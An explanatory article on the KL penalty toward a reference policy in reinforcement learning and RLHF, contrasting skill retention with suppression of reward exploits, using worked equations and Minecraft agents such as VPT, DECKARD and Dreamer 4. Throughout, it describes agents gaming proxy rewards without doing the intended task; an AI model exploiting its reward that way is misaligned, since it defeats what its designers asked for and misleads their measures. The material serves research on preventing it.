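# Why reinforcement learning penalizes departure from a pretrained policy: keeping skills or preventing reward exploits

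## What the penalty does and how to tell the two reasons for it apart

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Starting from a random policy is slow when rewards are rare, because an agent pressing random keys in a long game will almost never reach the first reward. Many projects therefore begin with behavior cloning, which trains the network to predict human demonstrators' actions, and switch to reinforcement learning once it imitates them passably. Language models go through much the same sequence, but they start with human text instead of recorded play.

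In the second stage, designers often add a penalty for drifting from the starting point. They keep a frozen copy of the pretrained network, called the reference policy, and measure the drift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Researchers give two reasons for this KL penalty. The first is skill retention, which means keeping pretrained abilities available until they help the agent earn reward. The second is exploit suppression, which means keeping the agent away from unusual behavior for which the reward is wrong. Evidence for one reason often doesn't support the other, and the two require rather different penalties.

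### The objective

Training with the penalty maximizes

J(π) = E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy in training, π₀ the reference policy, E[R] the average reward that π earns, and β a positive number, the coefficient, that sets the price of drifting. R is the proxy reward, the number that training actually uses. It may be a game score, a program's verdict on a mathematics answer, or the output of a reward model, which is a second network that has learned from human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. What the designers wanted is the true reward. Sometimes they can measure it separately, and they then keep it out of training.

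Nobody computes the divergence exactly for a language model, because there are too many possible answers to sum over. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual shortcut. The policy in training generates an answer. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer, the program calculates the difference between the log-probabilities that this policy and the reference assign to it, then adds up the differences. For a game-playing agent, the sum runs over the actions it takes in the states it visits. States that the policy never reaches add nothing to the sum, which matters a good deal when the penalty is meant to protect a skill for later.

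KL divergence is not symmetric, and its two directions penalize different things:

Reverse: KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) · log[π(a) / π₀(a)]

Forward: KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(a) · log[π₀(a) / π(a)]

The objective above uses the reverse direction, which weights each behavior by its probability under the trained policy. The penalty is large when the policy often does something the reference almost never did, and very small when it stops doing something the reference did occasionally. The forward direction weights each behavior by its probability under the reference instead. Its penalty grows without limit as the policy's probability of anything the reference did approaches zero, while a new behavior is penalized only for the probability it takes from old ones.

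Suppose the reference policy chooses an honest action with probability 0.95, idles with probability 0.049, and uses an exploit with probability 0.001. If a new policy never idles but keeps the other two actions in the same proportion, the reverse penalty is 0.05 and the forward penalty is infinite. If it instead raises the exploit's probability to one half and shrinks the other two in proportion, the reverse penalty is about 2.8 and the forward penalty about 0.7. By this arithmetic, the reverse direction suits exploit suppression and the forward direction suits skill retention. Most practice uses the reverse direction for both, partly out of convenience. As Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, the forward average runs over the reference's behavior and is hard to estimate from the current policy's samples.

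### The best policy under the penalty

The reverse-KL objective has an exact solution. For each action a,

π*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(R(a)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The derivation is short. Dividing the objective by −β turns it, up to a constant, into the KL divergence between π and the distribution on the right-hand side, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture, names the result the reward-tilted reference. Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

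Now give the three actions proxy rewards: 1 for the honest action, 0 for idling and 3 for the exploit. The formula yields these optimal policies:

| Exploit's probability in the reference | Coefficient β | Honest | Idling | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 97.4% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.001 | 0.25 | 24.2% | 0.02% | 75.8% |
| 0.05 (honest action 0.901) | 1 | 69.9% | 1.4% | 28.7% |

In the first row, the honest action is 950 times as likely as the exploit under the reference policy. With a coefficient of 1, the exploit's two extra points of reward multiply its relative probability by e², about 7.4, so the honest action remains far more likely. With a coefficient of 0.25, the same two points multiply it by e⁸, about 3,000, and the exploit becomes more likely. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives a condition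 under which two actions are equally likely, which occurs when the coefficient equals their difference in reward divided by their difference in log-probability under the reference. In this example, that coefficient is 2/ln 950, or about 0.29. If the reference already exploits 5% of the time, the honest action is only 18 times as likely, and the coefficient rises to about 0.69.

The protection therefore depends on the exploit being rare in the reference. The formula does not account for whether an action is wrong, so a good, honest strategy with a reference probability of 0.001 and a reward of 3 would get the same 0.8%. The penalty also never completely removes an exploit that the reference contains. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every action some probability, the optimal policy does too, and presents this as protection against a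 policy that narrows to a few actions. The same result means that the exploit keeps a nonzero probability.

With a forward penalty, the optimum is β·π₀(a)/(Λ − R(a)), where Λ is a constant larger than the highest reward. In the example, the exploit gets about 51% of the probability at a coefficient of 1. It would get about as much if the reference never used it, since GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward penalty can leave probability on high-reward actions the reference never takes. When there is a reward and the network is flexible, either direction of KL can produce one peak or several, depending mostly on the coefficient and on how the rewards compare with the reference probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore warn against the common shorthand that reverse KL is "mode-seeking" (it picks one peak of a distribution) and forward KL is "mass-covering" (it spreads over all of them),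 which describes fitting a restricted distribution to a fixed target.

This theory is hard to reconcile with at least one coefficient used in practice. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *ARMOR* that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used a coefficient of 0.001. At that setting, by GX-Chen and colleagues' calculation, a reward difference of only 0.1 makes one of two answers that are equally likely under the reference more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. An exploit that the reference produces at any measurable rate would make up essentially all of the optimal policy's output. If a policy trained this way does not exploit the reward, something other than the formula must explain it, such as training that stops well short of the optimum.

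### Forgetting, collapse and reward exploits

Forgetting is the loss of a pretrained skill while the network trains on something else. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, explain how it can happen even when the task never changes. They divide the states of a task into CLOSE states, which the agent meets from the start, and FAR states, which it reaches only after learning to get through the CLOSE ones, like the later levels of a video game. Every update on CLOSE states also alters the shared weights that govern behavior on FAR states, so after long practice on the first level, an agent that once played the later levels well may no longer be able to play them. The pretrained policy may have known only the later levels, or it may be a slightly faulty copy of an expert whose early mistakes keep it from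 getting far.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can lose a skill. The model can stop producing the old behavior, or it can still produce it in distorted form.

Collapse is the narrowing of a policy to a few repeated behaviors, so that it stops exploring or produces degenerate output. *ExToken* (2026) reports that a robot's trajectories on a set of object-handling tasks grew steadily more alike during reinforcement learning, and its performance plateaued early at a mediocre level. Collapse can happen even when the reward is not flawed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximizing expected reward itself, which the KL penalty counteracts but only with careful tuning.

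A reward exploit, also called specification gaming or reward hacking, is behavior that earns proxy reward without doing what the designers wanted. An agent that exploits its reward may have all its skills intact, and some exploits take considerable skill.

Recent papers often group these problems together. In a single sentence, *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) credits the penalty with mitigating language drift (text that stops reading like ordinary language, which overlaps with collapse), over-optimization of the reward, and catastrophic forgetting. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), on a language model for catalytic materials, lists language degradation, format drift and "exploitative outputs". He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, write that the penalty both preserves prior knowledge and mitigates reward hacking. *Fluent Alignment with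 Disfluent Judges* (2025) introduces the penalty as a guard against shortcuts in the reward model, then adds that it removes the need for a separate term to keep the output varied.

Other authors give only one reason, but they disagree on which. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies the penalty on the grounds that a policy may exploit errors in the reward model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that setting the penalty's coefficient to zero risks catastrophic forgetting. Both use the same equation. Even a correct list of the penalty's benefits may not show which of them mattered in a given system.

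### Taking the penalty away

An experimenter can tell the two reasons apart by removing the penalty and measuring both rewards. If the penalty was preventing an exploit, the agent now finds it, so the proxy reward rises and the true reward falls. If the penalty was preserving a skill that the task requires, the agent loses the skill and both rewards fall. The worked example shows the first pattern. Suppose the honest action has a true reward of 1 and the other two have a true reward of 0. Lowering the coefficient from 1 to 0.25 then raises the average proxy reward from 1.0 to 2.5 and reduces the average true reward from 0.97 to 0.24.

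Both may also rise, in which case the penalty was only limiting what the policy could learn. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a robot navigation policy performed better without the penalty, probably because it could then adapt to obstacle arrangements that were scarce in its pretraining data. (The designers had frozen much of the network, which gave it some protection against forgetting.) *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical counterpart. If a faultless checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a reverse KL penalty with any positive coefficient keeps the optimal policy from being fully correct whenever the reference policy is imperfect. For example, if the reference is right half the time and the coefficient is 1, the optimal policy is right 73% of the time.

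A second experiment, the true-reward control, helps separate the two reasons further. It removes the penalty and trains the agent on the true reward instead of the proxy, so the agent has no flaw to exploit. If training still fails, the earlier failure did not require an exploit, and forgetting, collapse or instability becomes a more likely cause. If training succeeds, the agent evidently kept or recovered the skills it needed without the penalty, and exploitation of the proxy becomes the more likely cause. The control requires a true reward that is practical to compute throughout training. Simulators often provide one, but for human preferences usually only another proxy is available.

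| What the penalty was doing | No penalty, proxy reward | No penalty, true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing an exploit | Proxy reward rises, true reward falls | Training succeeds |
| Retaining a skill | Both fall | Training fails |
| Only restricting the agent | Both rise | Training succeeds |

Neither experiment is conclusive by itself, because some exploits yield little reward. An agent may find a place where it can collect a small reward repeatedly, stay there, and never reach the part of the task where playing as intended earns ten times as much. Without the penalty, its proxy and true rewards both fall, as they would after forgetting. The true-reward control helps here, provided the true reward is not also given in that place, but recordings of what the agent did are usually better evidence than reward curves.

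The penalty may also help because pulling the policy toward the reference limits the size of each update as a side effect. Reinforcement learning updates a policy using data from a slightly older version of it, and too large an update can ruin the policy even if it has the needed skills and the reward is sound. *A Comedy of Estimators* found that the penalty can stabilize asynchronous training, in which the data come from much older copies of the policy. If the penalty helps in this way, removing it would lower both rewards, and training on the true reward without it would also fail, so the results would look like skill retention even if no skill was at risk.

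To tell stabilization from retention, an experimenter has to keep a limit on step size and remove only the anchor to the reference policy. Most current algorithms already include such a limit, called clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio in one round of updates. A study by He and colleagues treats the anchor and the step limit as separate tools, and tests moving part of the KL penalty from the initial policy to the current one. With another language model as judge, the resulting model beat the initial one in 88.4% of comparisons on a helpfulness task, against 80.9% for the standard method. At least on that task, some of the pull toward the initial policy was unnecessary.

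Training length also complicates the comparison, because a run without a penalty usually drifts further in the same number of steps. The fairer baseline is an unpenalized run stopped early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that, at equal KL distance from the reference policy, an explicit penalty produced more proxy reward than early stopping but no more true reward.

Overfitting can look like a reward exploit. Huang and colleagues trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters on problems with checkable answers, and the training reward rose while accuracy on held-out competition problems fell. The same standard of correctness applied to both sets, so the reward was not the cause. The model had learned solution patterns that worked on the training problems but not on new ones. When they resumed training from the best checkpoint, with that checkpoint as the reference,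 penalties with coefficients up to 0.1 only delayed the decline. A coefficient of 1 prevented the decline but also stopped further learning. An experimenter can distinguish overfitting from an exploit by measuring true reward on both the training tasks and new ones.

### What each reason implies for the design

If the aim is skill retention, the coefficient can decay. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the danger that the policy may lose pretrained behaviors before reinforcement learning has recovered them. Once a skill earns reward regularly, the reward maintains it, which is why the coefficient decays in the Minecraft experiments. By contrast, a flaw in the reward lasts as long as the reward does, so a penalty meant to suppress exploits has to stay above the point at which the exploit overtakes honest behavior (0.29 in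 the worked example) until training ends.

Periodically replacing the reference with the current policy also weakens the protection. Each round of training to the optimum multiplies the probabilities by exp(R/β) again, so four rounds at a coefficient of 1 produce the same policy as one round at 0.25, with the exploit at 76%. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) uses this equivalence to compare a decaying coefficient with periodic resets. The decaying coefficient did notably better than a fixed one, and the resets did better still. The paper attributes the resets' advantage to keeping the policy near a region where the reward model is accurate. So loosening the penalty can help even where exploits are the main worry, presumably for as long as the reward stays accurate in the region the policy moves into.

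The choice of states matters at least as much. A penalty meant to retain a skill should apply in the states where the pretrained policy has that skill, including states that the agent does not currently visit. Wołczyk and colleagues compare a penalty on stored states from pretraining with one on the states that the agent visits during reinforcement learning. The penalty on visited states failed completely when pretraining had covered only the later part of a task, because it also tied the agent to the reference in early states where the reference had learned nothing useful. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that, for a policy that mixes two non-overlapping behaviors, reverse KL weights damage to the old behavior by how often the policy still produces that behavior, so the penalty protects a skill's quality less as the policy uses the skill less.

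A penalty meant to suppress exploits should cover whatever the trained policy produces, especially where the reward pushes it hardest. Some recent methods for retaining skills apply no penalty there. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) penalizes only tokens with an advantage of zero, which the reward pushes neither up nor down, and adds some imitation of the initial model's answers to general prompts. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* penalizes only changes in the relative probabilities of verified-correct answers to prompts from an earlier task. Both are sensible ways to keep a skill, but neither penalizes an exploit in the new task.

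The experiments that tested that second method also show how the direction of the divergence affects retention. The researchers trained language models of three sizes on mathematics and then on chat. They scored the remaining mathematical skill on a scale where 100 is the level before chat training and 0 is the level after chat training without a penalty. From the smallest model to the largest, an ordinary reverse penalty scored 68, 26 and −340, so the largest model lost far more skill with this penalty than with none. An ordinary forward penalty scored 71, 73 and 45, and the new method, which also uses the forward direction, scored 72, 75 and 46. Most of the new method's advantage in retention over the reverse penalty therefore comes from the direction, and little comes from the restriction to correct answers. A reward model supplied the chat scores, so the experiment does not show whether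 any of these penalties suppressed exploits.

Drift and forgetting tend to go together. Lambert's textbook reports work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the forward divergence from the initial model, measured only on the new task, closely predicted the loss of old skills (R² = 0.96). The same work found that reinforcement learning on a policy's own samples stays nearer to the initial model than supervised fine-tuning does, even without a penalty. But reducing the divergence may not protect a skill. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) added a reverse penalty to the supervised fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model on financial and scientific questions. A weak penalty left forgetting essentially unchanged, and a stronger one could reduce learning of the new task without restoring the old abilities. The experiment used supervised training and applied the penalty only to answers on the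 new task, so it is stronger evidence against applying the penalty there alone than against using a penalty to keep skills.

Even a penalty computed on visited states usually compares actions, and small changes in action can lead an agent to very different states. The traffic, pandemic and insulin experiments therefore also include occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state.

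The two purposes also require different things of the reference policy. For skill retention, it must have the skill in the states where the agent will need it, and its rate of exploiting hardly matters. For exploit suppression, it can perform only moderately well as long as it rarely exploits. A reference cloned from people who cut corners offers weak protection, as the last row of the worked example shows. Huang and colleagues make the same point about reverse KL in mathematical reasoning, that a policy can narrow to a handful of shortcuts with little penalty if the reference already contains them.

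Either purpose also requires a reference that is not overconfident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) started with a reference whose average action achieved 60% of optimal performance, then narrowed the spread of its actions without changing the average. As the spread approached zero, the KL term and the gradients exploded, and the returns fell or stopped improving. Behavior cloning from a small set of demonstrations can produce such a reference, which gives almost no probability to actions the demonstrators did not take.

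## Minecraft: the penalty as protection against lost crafting skills

Minecraft is a video game set in a randomly generated world of blocks, where players gather materials and craft them into tools. A player starts by making a wooden pickaxe from logs, uses it to mine stone for a stone pickaxe and a furnace, uses those to get iron for an iron pickaxe, and can then mine diamonds. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained an agent at OpenAI to work through this sequence with a mouse and keyboard. They penalized it for departing from a policy cloned from human play. Their stated reason was that they expected the agent to otherwise forget how to do the later steps while it practiced the early ones.

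A group of language-model agents has since beaten Minecraft, according to *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026). VPT is still useful for studying the penalty because its designers also trained an agent without it.

### From web video to a diamond pickaxe

The agent sees the screen and chooses keypresses and mouse movements 20 times a second. Gathering a log takes 60 attack actions in a row, so an agent that starts with random actions almost never gets one. Videos of people playing are plentiful, but they don't record which keys the players pressed. Behavior cloning needs those actions as well as the images.

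Baker and colleagues therefore hired players and recorded their screens, keypresses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers a player's action from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting the action in advance, because the later frames show its effect. On recordings kept out of training, the model identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movement.

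The team then collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web, filtered it down to about 70,000 hours of suitable play, and used the model to label the actions. Behavior cloning on the labeled video produced what they called the foundation model. It chopped trees, swam, hunted animals and occasionally made a crafting table, the workbench that most tools require. It averaged 0.19 tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the hired players. A second round of cloning, on videos of people starting new worlds, produced the early-game model, which made 2.5 times as many tables and 6.1 times as many planks as the foundation model but showed no new behaviors.

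Reinforcement learning was the last stage of training and used a smaller network of 248 million parameters. In each episode, the agent had ten minutes in a new world to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a proficient human more than twenty. This stage ran for about 1.4 million episodes over six days. The agent would almost never have received a reward if only the pickaxe had counted, so it earned points for each item along the way, up to roughly the quantity a human player would gather.

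| Items | Rewarded quantity | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, planks, sticks, crafting table, wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, stone pickaxe, furnace | Between 1 (table) and 20 (planks) | 1 in total for each kind |
| Coal, torches | 5 coal, 16 torches | 2 in total for each kind |
| Iron ore, iron ingots, iron pickaxe | 3 ore, 3 ingots, 1 pickaxe | 4 in total for each kind |
| Diamonds | No limit | 8/3 per diamond |
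| Diamond pickaxes | No limit | 8 per pickaxe |

Because of the limits, an agent can't earn a large score just by chopping trees. The first eight logs earn one point in total, further logs earn nothing, and everything short of a diamond adds up to 24 points. The reward can still mislead the agent, though. For example, the quickest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down as soon as the wooden pickaxe is ready, but that leaves behind the crafting table the agent needs to make a stone pickaxe.

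### A penalty that fades during training

The foundation model never smelts iron when it starts a game with nothing. But its training videos include people using furnaces, so Baker and colleagues supposed that it might be able to smelt if it had ore and a furnace. They call this a latent skill. The skill earns no reward until the agent has learned all the earlier steps, and practice on those steps may erase it before then. Smelting happens in what Wołczyk and colleagues later called FAR states.

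The penalty added to the training loss is

L = ρ · KL(π₀ ‖ π)

where ρ is the coefficient, called β in the first section. This is the forward direction, the one better suited to keeping skills. The term replaces an entropy bonus, a common addition to reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for keeping its choices random so that it continues to explore. Baker and colleagues argue that random keypresses discover very little in Minecraft, where the next reward may be thousands of actions away. When the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another, they want it to do what a person might do. So the penalty also guides exploration, and removing it changes two things at once.

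The coefficient starts at 0.2, and each training iteration multiplies it by 0.9995, so it falls to about 0.027 after about 4,000 iterations. Baker and colleagues had found that a high coefficient kept the agent from optimizing the reward properly, while a low one did not protect its skills, so they started high and let the value decay. Eventually, they write, the agent can maximize the reward "regardless of how different its behavior has to be" from that of the pretrained policy.

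The schedule suits skill retention, because the reward takes over from the penalty as the agent advances. For exploit suppression, it is close to the opposite of what a designer would want. The agent is more likely to find a flaw in the reward late in training, when it is more capable and reaches situations that the designers may never have checked, and by then the penalty is at its weakest. Applying a forward penalty to the worked example from the first section gives a rough idea of the effect. The exploit, which the reference policy chooses one time in a thousand, makes up 90% of the optimal policy at a coefficient of 0.2 and 99% at 0.027. The percentages don't carry over to Minecraft, where rewards and penalties build up over 12,000 frames, but they do suggest that even the starting value might not hold back a profitable exploit. (The next section describes a real one, phantom crafting,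 that an agent learned while the penalty was on.)

### The run without the penalty

| Starting policy | KL penalty | Average reward | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No (entropy bonus instead) | Almost none | Occasional sticks, no reliable logs |
| Foundation model | Yes | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game model | Yes | About 25 | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
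| Early-game model | No | No more than about 4 | Crafting tables |

With the penalty, the agent that started from the early-game model made iron pickaxes in more than 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%. Human players with the same goal made iron pickaxes in 57% of episodes and found diamonds in 15%, but they made diamond pickaxes more often than the agent did, in 12% of episodes.

Without the penalty, the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, all of which the early-game model could already get before reinforcement learning began. Together they are worth at most 4 points, which explains the last figure in the table. Progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes, or roughly 290 iterations. The coefficient in the penalized run would still have been about 0.17 at that stage, so the comparison tests the strong penalty at the start. It doesn't show whether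 the weak penalty at the end helped.

By the tests in the first section, this looks much more like retention than exploit suppression. The proxy reward fell when the penalty was removed, whereas an agent newly free to exploit that reward should have earned more of it. Baker and colleagues measured no separate true reward. The closest measure is the rate of diamond pickaxes, the stated goal, which fell from 2.5% to zero, but the pickaxe is also part of the proxy. Still, having the items is very nearly what the designers wanted, so the run without the penalty is close to a true-reward control, and training failed anyway. The agent is also unlikely to have settled for a small repeatable reward, because it earns nothing more from sticks and planks once it has a full set.

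### Forgetting, narrowing, or damage from early updates

Baker and colleagues think the agent likely failed because it forgot, but their account of the experiment offers another explanation.

The runs with and without the penalty used different learning rates, which set how far each update moves the network's weights. The penalized agents trained at 2 × 10⁻⁵. When Baker and colleagues removed the penalty and kept that rate, the agent did not even learn to collect logs. This failure can't come from losing a latent skill before it could be rewarded, because logs earn points from the first minute and the early-game model already collects them. Baker and colleagues suspect that the penalty had kept individual updates from changing the policy too much. They tried five learning rates without the penalty and reported the best, 3 × 10⁻⁶, nearly seven times lower than the original rate.

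The problem probably starts with the value function, the part of the network that estimates future reward. Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the value function predicted. Behavior cloning doesn't train a value function, so at the start of reinforcement learning the predictions are worthless and many updates push the policy in arbitrary directions. VPT's value function started with all its weights at zero, which seemed to do less damage than random weights. *PIRLNav* (2023) used random weights for an agent that searches homes for objects. The cloned policy got worse as soon as reinforcement learning began, then recovered and ended slightly better than before. A navigation agent can recover because it keeps facing the same task, but an agent that loses a skill needed late in Minecraft in the first few hours of training may never get far enough to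 relearn it.

Both VPT runs also used clipping, but evidently clipping alone was not enough. The lower learning rate makes the comparison fairer in one respect, because it gives the unpenalized agent a reasonable chance of keeping its skills through the early updates. But it also means that a lucky first pickaxe changes the policy less. Slow learning alone is a poor explanation for why the agent stalled after 100,000 of a possible 1.4 million episodes, but a penalized run at the lower rate would have settled the question. An unpenalized run that trained the value function for a while before updating the policy might also have settled it.

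No one measured the forgetting, either. The missing skill was making a wooden pickaxe, the next step in the sequence, and there is little sign that the agent could do this before reinforcement learning. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) later reported that an early-game version of VPT made a wooden pickaxe in 0.0% of 1,000 hour-long episodes. That evaluation may understate the agent's abilities, because it also found crafting tables in only 4.7% of episodes, well below what Baker and colleagues' averages would suggest. A skill that almost never appears can still be latent, but its loss won't show up in ordinary play. To detect the loss, an experimenter would have to place the agent at a crafting table with planks and sticks, count how often it makes a pickaxe, and repeat this during training with and without the penalty. The studies of NetHack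 and a simulated robot arm measure forgetting directly.

The point where the agent got stuck also doesn't quite fit the forgetting account. An agent that regularly makes crafting tables, planks and sticks is already in a position to make a wooden pickaxe, whereas smelting is still far off. Perhaps the policy collapsed instead, learning that planks and sticks earn points and no longer trying anything else with them. Baker and colleagues mention an entropy bonus only for the agent that started from random weights, so the unpenalized run apparently had neither a penalty nor a bonus to keep it exploring. They would no doubt expect an entropy bonus to fail here, for the reasons they give against random keypresses, but they report no run that tried one in place of the penalty.

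The penalty's benefit is easier to explain if the problem was exploration. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a bound on how much an agent loses on an old task, which depends on the divergence measured in the situations that the old policy meets. It concludes that a penalty computed only on the current task can prevent forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old. An agent that is still chopping trees never meets a furnace, so the penalty can't directly constrain what it would do with one. But the human videos cover the whole game, including what people do at a crafting table. Each time the agent stands at one, the forward penalty discourages it from abandoning the step a human would take next. Once the agent takes that step often enough to earn points, the same process can repeat for later steps. On this reading, the penalty helps the agent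 progress one item at a time more than it preserves an unused smelting skill. Both effects would count as retention in the broad sense, since pretrained behavior stays available until it earns points, but only preserving unused skills remedies forgetting as such.

Baker and colleagues don't report how many times they ran each of these conditions or how much results varied between runs. Each run took about 144 hours on 80 GPUs and more than 56,000 CPUs, so they probably ran each condition only once. Cai, Mu and colleagues (2024), whose *MineStudio* toolkit offers VPT's penalized training as its method for online fine-tuning, describe the original reinforcement learning process as closed-source and difficult to replicate. A gap between 25 points and 4 is unlikely to be pure chance, but it is much less certain how much of it comes from forgetting.

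### What the penalty failed to keep

The penalty can preserve only skills the reference policy already has. The run that started from the foundation model used the penalty throughout but never learned to smelt iron, probably because the foundation model was too unlikely to smelt it even when it had the materials.

The reference model's visible skill was a poor guide to its eventual performance. Baker and colleagues had also trained a model to imitate recordings of people building houses. Before any reinforcement learning, this model made wooden and stone tools, which the early-game model did not. In a preliminary comparison, it learned faster at first, but after 800,000 episodes the early-game model had overtaken it and showed signs of smelting iron. This fits the idea of latent skills, since the early-game videos presumably showed more of the later game than ten minutes of house-building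 did. However, this was a single comparison, and its settings differed from those of the main experiments.

The penalty did little to preserve skills that never came to earn reward. In *GROOT*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked human judges to compare several agents on 30 Minecraft tasks, from building a snow golem to shearing a sheep. On their rating scale, the early-game model scored 22.2, the foundation model 20.7 and the agent after reinforcement learning 19.2, each with an uncertainty of just under 1. They report that the agent trained with reinforcement learning had lost most abilities not needed to get diamonds, and that it went looking for trees wherever they placed it.

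That is what a decaying penalty should produce. It preserves a skill while the skill may still lead to reward, and as the penalty weakens, the reward determines whether the skill remains. But VPT takes no instructions, and the judges saw only what it did unprompted. It may still have been able to shear a sheep even though it no longer did, which would be the first of the two kinds of loss that Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan distinguish.

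### Later Minecraft agents

Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023) adopted VPT's penalty for DECKARD, the agent in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*. A language model guesses which materials and tools each item requires, and the agent learns a separate policy for each item it must collect. Every policy starts from VPT, and training changes only the value function and some small added modules, about 2% of VPT's size. The KL term again replaces the entropy bonus. Its coefficient starts at 0.1 and is multiplied by 0.999 each iteration. Nottingham and colleagues say they use the term to prevent catastrophic forgetting early in training. They write that their experiments "reaffirmed the importance of this term", but they give no figures for a run without it.

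DECKARD seems to have had little to forget. Each policy trains on one item, in episodes of 1,000 steps, and begins with the necessary tools already in its inventory. (Giving VPT the tools in this way could also have tested it for latent skills.) Crafting takes a single action, so there is no crafting technique to lose. The policies for digging stone and chopping trees have separate modules, so training one can't overwrite the other. If the penalty mattered, it probably protected the skill being trained from bad early updates, or kept the agent exploring as a human would.

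DECKARD's reward could be exploited. Besides a point for obtaining the item, the agent earned a bonus when MineCLIP, a model that scores how well a video matches a text description, gave it a new highest score for the episode. Because MineCLIP's scoring is learned, it can be wrong about unusual footage. Nottingham and colleagues do not describe the penalty as protection against this. Giving the bonus only for a new highest score, whatever its purpose, at least prevents the agent from collecting the same bonus repeatedly.

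*MrSteve* (2024) provides the numbers that DECKARD lacks, though for a simpler task. The researchers tuned VPT to walk to a location 10 to 20 blocks away and tried four penalty coefficients. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded on each terrain.

| Coefficient | Flat | Plains | Mountain | River |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 85% | 97% | 13% |
| 0.0001 | 96% | 88% | 100% | 87% |
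| 0.001 | 95% | 78% | 17% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 84% | 83% | 87% | 7% |

Reaching the location is what the designers wanted, so these figures come close to a true reward. Without the penalty, the agent did well everywhere except at rivers. The researchers attribute the tuned agent's success on difficult terrain to the human play VPT learned from, and losing the ability to cross water would fit that explanation as a case of forgetting. Forgetting is a harder explanation to apply to the other rows. Larger coefficients should have preserved VPT's swimming at least as well, yet the agent did even worse at rivers. As the penalty grows, success on mountains drops from 100% to 17% and then returns to 87%, which looks more like large variation between training runs than an effect of the penalty. VPT's single comparison may also reflect such variation, although its gap was much larger relative to the scale.

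*Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained on about 100,000 generated tasks, such as finding and breaking a particular block shown from another camera angle. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average success rate from 7% to 28%. A reverse KL penalty toward the cloned policy was used to preserve knowledge and stabilize training. Without it, performance fluctuated and then collapsed in the later stages. The simulator itself checked whether the target object had changed, so there was little for the agent to exploit.

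Latent skills don't explain a late collapse well, because by then the agent was already earning rewards for the tasks. Continuing instability or narrowing seems more likely. If so, a penalty that faded on VPT's schedule might have become too weak while the agent still needed it. The same experiments also measured retention directly. During cloning, the network had learned to point to the target and to judge whether it was visible. Reinforcement learning trained neither ability, and both were almost intact afterward. But this measurement compares the agent before and after reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much of the retention was due to the penalty.

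Dreamer 4, an agent built by Hafner and colleagues, comes nearest to using the penalty to prevent reward exploits. It never plays the real game during training. It uses 2,541 hours of the recordings that OpenAI collected for VPT to learn a world model, which predicts how the screen will change after each action, and a reward model, which predicts when an item will earn a reward. Reinforcement learning then relies entirely on these predictions. The penalty is a reverse KL toward a frozen copy of the cloned policy, with a fixed weight of 0.3. Hafner and colleagues chose the reverse direction to keep the agent within "the space of reasonable behaviors".

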